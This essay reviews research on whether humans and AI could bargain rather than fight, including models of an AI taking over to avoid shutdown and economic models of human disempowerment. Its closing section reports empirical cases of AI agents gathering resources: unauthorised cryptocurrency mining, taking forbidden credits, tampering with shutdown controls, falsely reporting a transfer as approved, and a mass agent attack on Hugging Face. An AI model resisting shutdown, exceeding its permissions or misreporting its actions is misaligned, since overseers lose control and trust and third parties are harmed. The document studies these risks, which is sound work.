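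Goldstein expects AI to become stronger in sudden jumps. More data and computing power have improved AI systems steadily, but some abilities have appeared abruptly as the systems grew. AI may also speed up its own development, and METR's 2026 finding that AI had accelerated research at Anthropic gives this some support. However, better AI does not automatically make machines stronger relative to humans. As long as people command most AI systems, they can use them to defend themselves, and p could stay the same while both sides become far more dangerous.

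Some deals themselves change the balance of power. Before the Winter War of 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Goldstein expects similar trouble over whether AIs may improve themselves and whether humans keep an off-switch. Handing over resources raises the same problem, because chips and power stations are valuable in peacetime and also useful in a war. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave and so made them a bigger threat.

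Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right to self-improve would give the machines a little more power. This seems too pessimistic. Fearon found that bargaining over a source of power leads to war only when the smallest possible transfer causes a large jump in strength. Humans could therefore hand over computing power in small amounts and stop if the machines broke the agreement, as long as no single addition made the machines much stronger.

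A side might also attack because it expects an advantage from striking first, which political scientists call preemptive war. Suppose the machines would win with probability 0.65 if they struck first, by cutting off the electricity supply, but only 0.35 if humans struck first and seized the data centres. If war would also do each side harm equivalent to losing 10 per cent of the resources, the machines would attack unless they had at least 55 per cent, and humans would attack if the machines had more than 45, so no division would satisfy both. Fearon doubted that this alone often causes wars, because the leaders of 1914 believed strongly in striking first but had already lived at peace for years with the same weapons. An AI with copies in many countries would lose less if humans struck first, so it would have less reason to attack before they did.

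### Conventions for limiting a war

Goldstein's remaining cause is about how far a war would go once it started. Enemies often observe limits they never negotiated, such as stopping at a coastline or not using poison gas. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points, choices that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to make them. For instance, people who have to pick the same positive number without talking tend to pick 1.

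Goldstein gives an example in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. Among humans, shared conventions can provide that confidence, partly because both sides have similar things to lose. For example, a country that bombs enemy cities can expect the enemy to bomb its cities in return.

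AIs might have no cities or civilians to protect, and germs would not harm them. Their data centres could stand inside human cities, so humans could not attack them without killing people. Goldstein suggests publishing "price lists", an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, that state which computing cluster the AIs would lose for each human city they destroyed. He also suggests giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to defend. But a territory full of power stations and chip factories would make the machines much stronger.

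AIs may have less trouble with human conventions than he fears. Language models have been trained on a great deal of writing about the Geneva Conventions and the history of limited wars, so they can identify where humans expect each other to stop. AIs and humans could also talk, and Fearon thought it far-fetched that two or three states would fail to coordinate when they all preferred the same outcome and could communicate.

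It is also unclear whether a lack of limits makes war more likely to start. If both sides expect a war to cost them 0.3 each, the bargaining range at even odds widens from 40–60 per cent to 20–80 per cent, which leaves more divisions that both would prefer to war. But Baliga and Sjöström analyse a model in which higher costs make war more likely. Each side can try to seize something in a way that prevents it from backing down, as a country might by occupying disputed land. The more a war would cost, the more the other side will concede to avoid it, so seizing things becomes more tempting. If both sides seize something at once, neither can back down, and war follows.

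### A model of confrontation over shutdown

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that must decide whether to seize control before humans turn it off. While it runs, it earns a reward of 1 per period. Humans shut it down permanently with probability s in each period, unless it pays a one-off cost C to take over, after which nobody can stop it. The AI values each period at γ times the one before. Its gain from confrontation is then

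Δ = γ/(1 − γ) − C − 1/(1 − γ(1 − s))

The first two terms are what the AI gets by taking over, and the last is what it gets by cooperating. For a patient AI with γ = 0.99 that faces a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per period, cooperation is worth 50.25 and takeover is worth 99 − C, so it fights if the cost C is less than 48.75 periods of reward. A less patient AI with γ = 0.9 that faces a 10 per cent risk fights only if the cost is below about 3.7 periods.

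Saklakov then lets human authorities choose between trusting the AI and trying to shut it down first. The payoffs are mostly described in words, with the human payoff listed first.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trust it | High, high | Very low, the value of taking over |
| Humans act first | Moderate, zero | Low, low |

In an equilibrium, neither side would gain by changing only its own choice. Saklakov concludes that conflict is the only equilibrium if Δ is zero or more, meaning the AI loses nothing by fighting. Humans know that the AI would betray their trust, so they act first, and the AI expects this and fights. If Δ is negative, trust and cooperation can be stable.

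The argument for this is informal and has gaps. When Δ is exactly 0, the AI gains nothing from betrayal, so trust and cooperation are still an equilibrium by the usual definition. When Δ is positive, the argument also requires the AI to prefer resisting a shutdown to accepting it, which is true only if its "low" payoff from open conflict is above zero.

The assumption that a takeover always succeeds is more important. If a failed attempt meant immediate shutdown, the patient AI above would need about a 51 per cent chance of success before it fought, even if fighting had no other drawbacks. Many AIs of roughly human-level power would have a lower chance than that.

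The conflict also depends on the humans' threat to turn the AI off. If s were zero, cooperation would be worth 100 to the patient AI and takeover at most 99, so it would have no reason to fight. In this model, humans could therefore have peace if they were able to promise believably never to turn the AI off. They would be foolish to promise this to an AI they did not trust, but they might make a weaker promise, such as to store its data and restart it later. Saklakov's humans can only trust or attack, so the model cannot show whether such a bargain would work.

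### Measurement, caps and property rights

To reduce disagreement about who would win, Goldstein proposes better tests of the AI abilities that matter in war, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that include AIs. The tests would help only if the AIs did not hide their abilities, and they would have a reason to hide them if humans restricted the highest-scoring systems. The AIs would also need a fair idea of human strength, which armed forces keep secret.

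Better measurement could even cause a preventive war. Humans may be content to wait if they do not know that the machines' chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent, but a reliable forecast of that rise would give them a reason to attack at once.

Goldstein therefore also proposes limiting how fast AI improves and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. In the two-period example, with the later period counting double, a limit that kept the machines' chance below 0.7 would be enough. At 0.7, humans could get up to 1 + (2 × 0.2) = 1.4 from peace, the same as from attacking. The machines might have reason to accept such a limit. Fearon notes that a rising power can gain by restraining its own growth if doing so prevents an attack.

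A cap is hard to enforce, however. Competing companies and countries would each gain by exceeding it, and a hidden breach would be the sort of sudden jump that makes war most likely. The cap could also make the machines, rather than humans, the declining side. If human defences kept improving while the machines did not, the machines might strike before their chances got worse.

Another proposal is to give AI systems the right to own property and make contracts. Goldstein cites *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), his paper with the legal scholar Peter Salib, which argues that these rights would let AIs and humans trade, and that both would lose the benefits of trade if they fought. In the bargaining model, this increases what each side loses by going to war. If war would end trade worth 0.2 to each side, each side's total loss rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and at even odds the machines would accept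 as little as 20 per cent of the resources. Unlike an alignment technique, the proposal does not depend on changing what the machines want.

But trade did not prevent the First World War, even though the main opponents had been important trading partners. AIs would also have to believe that humans would respect their property, even though a parliament could later repeal the rights it had granted. Property could set off Ethelred's trap too, because an AI could spend its earnings on more computing power. And trade discourages war only while each side has something the other wants, so machines that could make everything themselves would lose little by ending trade.

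### Machines too strong to bargain with

The most serious objection to relying on bargains is that a far stronger machine would have no reason to make one. Goldstein accepts this for machines beyond the human-level range he studies, because the losses from fighting fall towards zero as one side becomes much more powerful.

Suppose the machines had a 99.9 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting it would lose them the equivalent of 0.01 per cent of the resources. They could then expect a net 99.89 per cent from fighting, so they would give up at most 0.11 per cent to avoid it. They would also have to make sure that humans kept the agreement. If guarding against sabotage, or against people building a rival superintelligence, took more than 0.11 per cent of the resources, the machines would do better to fight. If it took less, a deal would be possible, but it could still leave humans with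 far less than they have now.

How much bargaining can help humans depends on how long AI stays near human-level power. Goldstein thinks this range of power is wide, but if AI passes through it in a year or two, there will be little time to set up courts and inspections or build a record of kept promises. Humans would also be most tempted to attack during this period, because they could still win and would expect to have almost no bargaining power later.

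## What humans would get once machines no longer need them

Even if humans and machines avoid a war, people could end up much poorer than they are today. A machine that is almost certain to win would give up only a small share of the resources to avoid fighting, and humans might need more than that to live on. Whether they get more depends on what they can still offer the machine, how much they can harm it, and how much it cares about them.

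### Paperclips and zinc

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) asks how a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare would treat people who own something it wants. In his example, the machine makes paperclips and humans own the zinc, which it can buy or steal. He takes away the humans' advantages one at a time and checks whether anything would still restrain the machine.

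He begins with humans who can punish theft, for instance by cutting off the machine's electricity. The machine would rather steal than trade, but would rather trade than be punished, so it trades if it expects humans to punish it. They will do so only if punishing the theft is less of a burden than putting up with it. Societies tolerate some crime for the same reason, because catching every thief would take too many resources.

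Thompson then makes the machine too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals nearby. People can move some of their production to a rival that takes less, so the machine may prefer to "skim", taking little enough that they stay. Suppose, with invented figures, that people produce 100 tonnes of zinc a year. The machine can skim 40 tonnes every year, or it can take all 100 once and then get only 10 a year, because people have moved away. If it values each year's zinc at δ times the previous year's, it skims when

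40/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 10δ/(1 − δ)

which is true if δ is at least two-thirds.

Even with no rivals and nobody able to leave, a superintelligence would have reason to leave people something, because people who lose everything have little reason to keep producing. Thompson takes this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who compared early rulers to bandits who settle down. A bandit passing through a village takes everything, while one who expects to rob it for years leaves enough for the next harvest. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. It might also commit to a fixed tax so that people would invest more. He warns that giving AI systems only short-term goals, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could backfire because such systems would take everything immediately.

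In Thompson's bleakest case, the machine gets only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing only what they need to live on, so robbing them is not worth the trouble. A machine that wants more zinc then has to pay for it in advance. It will do so if the zinc, discounted for the wait, is worth more to it than any other use of the payment. Thompson borrows this argument from Peter Leeson's work on west central Africa before colonial rule, where producers protected themselves from bandits by keeping little worth stealing and taking payment before they produced the goods.

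Thompson describes humans as worse off in this case than under the patient tax collector. But under his own payoffs they are better off if the machine pays, because they get the full benefit of trade. If withholding production worked this well, people who were paying the tax should try it too. The obvious response would be for the machine to force them to work, but his one-chance model does not allow that.

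He argues that a patient owner would give its slaves food, health care and education if that made them produce more. But an owner's self-interest protects workers only if replacing them is expensive. Many Caribbean sugar planters in the 18th century worked enslaved people to death because they could buy replacements cheaply.

### When robots can run the mine

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: humans cannot punish the machine, they cannot leave, and the machine is too impatient to care about future production. His argument also depends heavily on the assumption that human output stays worth having.

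Suppose the machine in the zinc example can spend the equivalent of 300 tonnes on robots. It takes all the zinc people produce in the first year, and after that the robots run the mine and deliver 100 tonnes a year. The table gives the total value of each plan in tonnes of this year's zinc.

| Value of next year's zinc compared with this year's | Steal everything | Tax people | Replace people with robots |
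|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 110 | 80 | −100 |
| 75% | 130 | 160 | 100 |
| 90% | 190 | 400 | 700 |
| 95% | 290 | 800 | 1,700 |

The impatient machine in the top row robs people, and the moderately patient one taxes them. The more patient machines replace them, because robots are an investment that pays off over many years. Patience therefore protects people only as long as the machine gets more from taxing them than from running the mine itself.

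Thompson defends the assumption with comparative advantage. A superintelligence might have better uses for its computing power than making zinc, and leave that work to humans. As with wages, this shows that human labour is worth something, but not that it is worth as much as the land and energy people need. In the earlier farmland example, the land that fed one worker could power ten machines that each did the same work.

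He also considers a self-sufficient machine that has no use for anything humans own. He writes that it would have little reason to steal but could still harm people through side effects such as pollution. He adds that people might pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could pay with.

### A machine that cannot trust its own creations

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) gives a different reason for restraint. Gans starts with economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's model of a "jungle" economy, where the strong take whatever they want from the weak without losing anything. In this model, an AI that is stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources ends up with everything.

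This leaves out how the AI became so strong. In Gans's model, a new paperclip AI has no power over anyone and must use resources to gain it, drawing at each step on what it has already taken from weaker people. If every increase in power uses 2 units and lets it take 5 more, it continues until it has everything. If overpowering the strongest people would use more than they own, it leaves them alone.

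Gans then assumes that an AI can become more powerful only by switching on a separate AI that specialises in gaining power. The specialist would have its own goal and would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI, so it could take everyone's resources, including the paperclip AI's. The paperclip AI would have the same trouble controlling the specialist as people have controlling AI. If it were clever enough, it would foresee this and never switch the specialist on. It could still build AIs that research better ways to make paperclips, because those would have no power to take anything.

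Gans doubts that the paperclip AI could solve this by giving the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it gains. The specialist could never be certain that it had gained enough power or finished its job, so it might keep using resources that the paperclip AI would otherwise use. But he concedes that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goal. Thompson avoids the argument by considering a superintelligence strong enough to control any AI it creates.

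The argument is least convincing for the most capable machines. A superintelligence would presumably be better than people at alignment research, and might solve the problem they could not. Even if it held back, a company, an army or a more reckless AI could still build the specialist.

Gans adds that an AI without power could not make humans worse off, because it would have to trade for everything it wanted. But trade protects only the people who take part in it, not a tenant whose landlord gets a higher offer, as in Moravec's market version of the conflict.

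### Better than war, worse than before

In a formal model, Mohseni compares a peaceful deal with the pre-AI baseline, which is how well off humans were before the machines existed. Most work on bargaining compares a deal with war instead. The disagreement point is what each side would get without an agreement. If humans would lose half their welfare when talks failed, they would accept any deal that left them with more than half. Such a deal could be peaceful and better for both sides than no agreement, but still leave people much worse off than if nobody had built the machines.

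Humans have two kinds of leverage over an AI that does not care about them. First, it may need their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Mohseni defines the AI's independence as the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without these. Second, humans can inflict losses on the AI, measured as the share of its greatest possible output that it would lose if bargaining failed.

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands. Humans then need only 10 per cent of all resources to be as well off as they were with all of them before. If sustaining their labour takes less than that, the AI could give them 10 per cent, use the other 90 per cent at full productivity, and produce 90 units. It gains from this deal if it is less than 90 per cent independent, meaning that it would produce fewer than 90 units by taking everything and working alone. An AI that is 80 per cent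 independent would gain 10 units from the deal, while one that is 95 per cent independent would lose 5.

The table shows the most an indifferent AI would give up for human help if humans cannot hurt it and sustaining their labour takes no more than 1 per cent of resources. The last column uses the formula from Mohseni's calculations, in which each addition to people's resources benefits them less than the one before.

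| AI's independence | Largest share it would give humans | Human welfare at that share (before AI = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 157 |
| 80% | 20% | 137 |
| 90% | 10% | 100 |
| 95% | 5% | 62 |
| 99% | 1% | 15 |

The table omits the AI's capability because capability alone doesn't change the largest share the AI would give people. An AI that is a thousand times as productive gains a thousand times as much from human help, but it also produces a thousand times as much alone. In this model, greater capability hurts people if it also makes the AI less dependent on them.

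The AI might also pay much less than these maximums. If it has all the bargaining power, it pays people only enough to keep them working or to match what they would have without a deal, whichever is more. People could therefore fall below the baseline while the AI still depended on them completely, much as medieval lords depended on serfs. Competition between AIs for human help would raise the payment, but never above the share in the table.

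Competition among humans would reduce what they get. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. Only people who control something the AI cannot get elsewhere avoid this. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls such a resource, perhaps the supply of computer chips, and stays above that baseline until the AI is about 92 per cent independent, even if the AI cares nothing for them. Everyone else needs the AI to care about them a great deal to stay above it, even when the AI is only 50 per cent independent. The gap arises because the example assumes that everyone else is a weaker bargainer and has more to lose from conflict.

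The ability to hurt the AI adds directly to what humans can demand. If they could destroy 15 per cent of a fully independent AI's output, the AI would leave them up to 15 per cent of resources, more than the 10 per cent they need. Mohseni expects this leverage to shrink, because sabotage that destroys 10 units matters a great deal to an AI producing 100 and very little to one producing 10,000. That may not hold for some attacks, such as a computer virus that disabled a tenth of all data centres, which would do the same proportional damage to a large machine economy as to a small one. However, a fully independent AI that faced such a threat would be better off without humans, so it would have a reason to disarm them.

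### How much a machine would have to care

Once an AI doesn't need humans and has nothing to fear from them, humans stay above the baseline only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni gives the AI two aims, its own goal and human welfare. The AI's alignment, α, is the weight it puts on human welfare, and the remaining weight, 1 − α, goes to its own goal.

Let x be the share of resources humans need, b their welfare at the baseline, and κ the amount of its own goal that the AI could achieve with all the resources. Leaving humans their share costs the AI κx and gains b in human welfare. To be willing to do so, it needs an alignment of at least

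κx/(κx + b)

With x at 0.1 and b at 0.63, as in the example above, the minimum alignment is 0.14 when κ is 1, 0.61 when κ is 10, 0.94 when κ is 100 and 0.99 when κ is 1,000. As the AI gets better at turning land into paperclips, it gives up more paperclips by leaving land to people, so it has to care about them more. These numbers depend on the units for comparing paperclips with human welfare, but in any fixed units the required alignment approaches 1 as κ grows.

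This result depends on the AI's goal being insatiable. If the goal is satiable, the value of extra land to the AI stops growing at some point, and the required alignment stops rising too. In Mohseni's simulations, among cases where the AI was highly independent, a strong bargainer and able to do people great harm, the median required alignment was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability and 0.51 if it did not.

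Christiano's argument that very slight concern might be enough seems to contradict this, since sparing Earth would take less than a billionth of what a spacefaring machine could own. The two arguments differ in how the machine weighs human survival against its other goals. Suppose a machine values human survival as much as a trillion paperclips. It would spare people if it could make only half a trillion from the land and energy they use, but not once better factories could make 500 trillion. Owning the rest of the solar system would make no difference, because Earth would still yield 500 trillion paperclips. Christiano's machine is more like a person who sets aside a small fraction of their income for minor concerns, and it could spare people more easily as it got richer. Nobody knows which of these a superintelligence would resemble.

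Mohseni acknowledges that he assumes, and does not prove, that as AI becomes more capable, it also becomes more independent and a stronger bargainer, that humans lose more from conflict with it, and that the damage they can do matters less to it. Full independence would require AI that can do all human work and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. If new tasks for humans keep appearing, the AI might never become fully independent. Mohseni also accepts that the required alignment could stay well short of perfect if resources became more useful to humans as fast as the AI became more capable. He doubts this could continue forever, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

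Some partnerships in biology last even though the partners are very unequal, such as the one between cells and their mitochondria, which supply most of the cells' energy. Mohseni argues that these partnerships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to perform one of their essential functions.

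Even machines that care about people might be displaced by machines that don't. If caring machines leave 10 per cent of their resources to humans, uncaring machines that keep everything will grow faster. Monitors can cancel this advantage by catching one in five uncaring machines and taking half the resources of each one caught, an average loss of 10 per cent. But if caring machines do the monitoring, the chance of catching offenders falls as uncaring machines spread. If monitors would catch 40 per cent of offenders when nearly all machines cared, uncaring machines die out if they hold less than half of the machines' resources and take over if they hold more. Moravec's "police" clauses have the same weakness, because they rely on law-abiding companies outnumbering the rogues.

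### Losing influence without a negotiation

Mohseni mostly treats humanity as a single party that bargains with AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their leverage without any AI seeking power and without any negotiation.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even dictators depend on some cooperation. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, but it could survive if machines spread it.

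AI could remove the need for people in all these roles. A company that kept human managers would lose business to one that did not. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies could spend their profits lobbying against laws that protect human jobs. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs. Absolute disempowerment could happen if AI systems outbid people for land and energy, as in Moravec's forecast, after people had lost the political power to tax the winners. Companies might also stop maintaining supply chains that only humans need.

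The Gulf oil states, which Moravec used as a model of comfortable retirement, offer some evidence. Mohseni cites research showing that governments that depend little on taxes tend to be less accountable to their citizens. But many Gulf citizens live well, and Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, has kept them. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. None of these examples fully tests the argument, because all these governments still need people to staff their armies, police forces and ministries.

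*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while humans lose power. This is a weakness, because a slow decline gives people time to interrupt it while they still have votes and jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make this difficult, since those who resist using AI would fall behind those who use it. AI might force countries to choose between democracy and the ability to compete, a choice that oil wealth did not force on Norway.

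### Less needed, but also less in the way

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) supports Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems property rights, partly so that they can pursue their goals openly. In the discussion that followed, Barnett argued that as humans lose influence, AIs can harm them more easily but have less reason to. He pointed out that hunter-gatherers almost never get in the way of anyone's plans today, but if they ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

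This is a good answer to the fear that machines would attack humans as rivals, because they would have one less reason to fight people who could no longer switch them off or build a competitor. It is a much weaker answer to the fear that machines would want the resources humans depend on. Hunter-gatherers once occupied most of the habitable world, but farmers and states took nearly all of it because they wanted the land. Many of the remaining hunter-gatherers live in deserts, forests or the Arctic, where farming is difficult. Barnett considers a similar comparison with wild animals, which lose their homes when people clear forests, but he doubts that machines would treat humans this way.

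Earlier in the discussion, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had argued that the terms of any deal would keep getting worse for humans. As war became less damaging to the AIs and humans had less to offer, the AIs could demand more and more, until all they offered was a painless death to people who did not resist. Barnett answered that even if AIs extorted resources from people, he did not think people would end up worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would make the economy so much larger. He expected humans to get at least a comfortable retirement.

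In Mohseni's model, a larger economy makes people cheaper to support, but it gives an AI that neither needs them nor cares about them no reason to do so. Mohseni agrees with Barnett about one case, in which AIs can get everything they want without taking anything humans have. Humans then keep what they had before AI, even if bargaining fails. This condition isn't met even if AIs only outbid people for land or energy.

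Barnett and Byrnes also disagreed about whether laws could protect people. Byrnes argued that human institutions work because nearly everyone, including most police officers and judges, wants to follow social norms, and that powerful AIs might not. Barnett thought people had adopted property rights and contracts because these made cooperation easier, and that AIs would adopt similar rules for the same reason. Barnett's argument, like Hanson's about shared law, doesn't show that the AIs' rules would include humans.

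Many people also want to be able to correct the machines, which a comfortable retirement would not include. Mohseni agrees that an AI with a goal that can be fully satisfied would have little reason to harm people who cared only about consumption. But an AI with any goal of its own loses something each time people correct it, so it would let them keep doing so only if it cared about them to some extent.

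## What present AI systems show about acquiring resources

AI systems have occasionally taken computing power, credits or access without being told to. This supports premise 2, that machines will want ever more resources, only if the systems took these things for some purpose beyond their assigned task. Most of the evidence comes from agents, which here means language models that can run programs and use other tools.

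### Cryptocurrency mining during training

The clearest reported case of an AI system acquiring resources happened during the training of ROME, an agent built mainly for programming tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' own account, reports that a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the alerts recurred, and their timing matched episodes in which the agent was running code. The developers also found that some processors meant for training had been mining cryptocurrency.

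No prompt included an instruction to mine cryptocurrency, and mining did not help with the training tasks. This makes ROME look a little like Omohundro's chess robot. But the robot had a use for money, and the mining alone does not show that ROME did.

The developers called these events "instrumental side effects" of training by trial and reward. Another possibility is that ROME ran a familiar series of commands without aiming to acquire anything. An agent tries many different actions during this kind of training, and ROME had learned from about a million public code repositories, some of which probably contained mining software. It would help to know whether the agent tried to keep or spend what it mined, and whether it mined more when mining paid better.

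### Three explanations

An agent might gather resources because it has a stable drive to acquire them across many situations, whatever its task. It might gather them only because they help with an assigned task, and stop when they no longer do. Or it might be imitating stories in its training data about desperate people and power-hungry machines.

These explanations overlap. A model could learn from human writing that money is useful and then take money to help it finish a job, or imitation could become a lasting habit. But the explanations predict different results when researchers change one part of a test.

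| Change to the test | Stable drive | Means to a task | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra resources no longer help with the task | Agent still takes them | Agent stops | Depends on whether the scene still resembles a familiar story |
| The wording changes but the options stay the same | Little change | Little change | Possibly a large change |
| Developers remove such stories from the training data | Little change, unless the stories created the drive | Little change | Agent takes less |

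### Credits that belong to another team

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested the first row of the table by giving ten models seven computer tasks of the kind a remote office worker might do. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits, and the agent can move credits from another team without the required approval. In another, the agent can run a job under an account it wasn't assigned, which has a higher computing quota. Shortcuts in the other tasks include tampering with the controls that shut a machine down. The prompts never mention the shortcuts, so the agents have to find them.

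Each model tried every task three times under eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did so. The table gives the rates for six of the conditions, each based on 210 runs.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
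| Same, but the task is described as critical | 1.9% |
| Same, but the rules are vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |

The last two rows are the best evidence for the task explanation. Agents with a stable drive for credits or computing time should often take them when allowed to, even if the task does not need them, but the agents tested almost never did. The evidence is not strong, because the difference is between about 17 runs and one, and the rates combine all seven tasks, only some of which involve resources.

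Dramatic wording had almost no effect on the rate. Calling the task critical left it unchanged, and adding an existential threat lowered it slightly. This counts against imitation, since a model acting out a story should respond to higher stakes.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also reviewed the records of all 86 cases and found that the agent tried the official route first in at least 74. When the official route was blocked in the credits task, the model GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Some agents also gave false accounts of their actions, including one that described an unauthorised transfer as approved by finance.

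In a follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did an approved way to report being stuck. If an agent takes credits because it has no other way to finish, letting it report failure removes much of its reason to take them.

### Two agents and no food

Sugarscape is a simulation from the 1990s in which simple programs compete for food on a grid. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) built a version with eight language models controlling the agents. An agent loses energy whether it moves or stands still, and dies when it runs out. It can collect energy, share it, have offspring, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt includes no instruction to survive, but it describes how agents die and lists killing as a way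 to get energy.

In the harshest test, two agents start side by side with little energy and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials.

The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. The samples are small, as the published figures fit six trials per condition. On that count, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and a gap that large would appear about 8 per cent of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

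Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked out of a genuine survival instinct, because it became less aggressive when told it was playing a game. But an instinct that one sentence can nearly remove is not very stable. Imitation of human writing explains the change at least as well, since people write differently about starvation than about games. The researchers trace the behaviour to the survival reasoning in human writing, so their explanation is closer to imitation than the word "instinct" suggests.

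The simulation also offers slight evidence about whether AI agents' wants have limits. When food was plentiful, agents running GPT-4.1-mini stopped exploring once they had enough energy and could have no more offspring, while those running GPT-4o continued.

### Draining a shared reserve

Agents with limited needs can also use up a resource that others depend on. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, put four copies of one model in charge of four households that shared an energy reserve. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, in 180 runs of 24 rounds each.

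In the main version, each household needs 10 kilowatt-hours a night and collects 7.25 during the day, so it needs 2.75 from the reserve, or 11 for all four households. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full and slowly when it is nearly empty. When it could replace 11 or more kilowatt-hours a round, all three models kept it close to half full or better. When it could replace at most 9.17, the models' requests over the first 12 rounds averaged about 1.2 times that amount, and the reserve had fallen below half full by rounds 5 to 7. If each household had drawn half a kilowatt-hour less per night, the reserve could have replaced what they took.

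The agents' instructions explain some of this. Each agent was told to protect its own electricity supply for as long as the run lasted. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone, but no request to cooperate, and the agents could not communicate. An agent could request only what its household lacked that night, so the experiment could not show whether it would have hoarded the reserve.

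Selfishness alone does not explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish households would preserve the reserve for their own later use if they valued each round 95 per cent as much as the one before. At 90 per cent, they would drain it whenever it was scarce. The models therefore behaved like impatient users, and the resulting shortages hurt their own households.

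The experiment is more relevant to Moravec's market version of the conflict than to a drive for resources. The households' needs never grew, but anyone else who depended on the reserve would have lost it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises the investigation by METR, which read the agents' messages and records. Agents given an impossible task had looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face reported that the attackers had reached internal datasets and service credentials.

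METR reported in August that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. If so, the agents sought access to get a good score, which fits the task explanation, even though they appeared to be gathering allies and access for their own ends. METR inferred the motive partly from what the agents wrote, and a model's account of its reasons can be wrong.

That motive did not protect Hugging Face. The agents needed no hostility towards the company and no endless wants to attack it.

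Wang and colleagues used 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 to recreate the first step of the incident, in which agents start asking each other for help. Half of them could not finish their task because another agent had a key they needed. A configuration file mentioned a message board that nobody had told the agents to use. Eleven of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for it, the first after 62 seconds. In a control run where the file did not mention the board, none of the 70 agents posted. No agent handed over a key, because those that had one never looked at the board.

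In another version, the prompt forbade agents to message each other, but 39 of 50 agents without keys did so anyway. The prompt also included a sentence about scoring, which may have encouraged them. As in the office tasks, agents that could not finish their task were much more likely to do something nobody had assigned.

Wang and colleagues also collected public reports of incidents involving agents. In 72 of these, an agent caused harm outside a test or demonstration. The most common harm was lost data (32 cases), followed by leaked data and agents getting out of restricted environments (10 each). In 62 of the 72, nobody had attacked the agent. It was doing its job and missed an ordinary danger, such as a test database that was also the live one. Resource gathering may be under-reported, though, because a company will notice a deleted database sooner than an agent using spare computing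 power.

### Goals from users and habits from training

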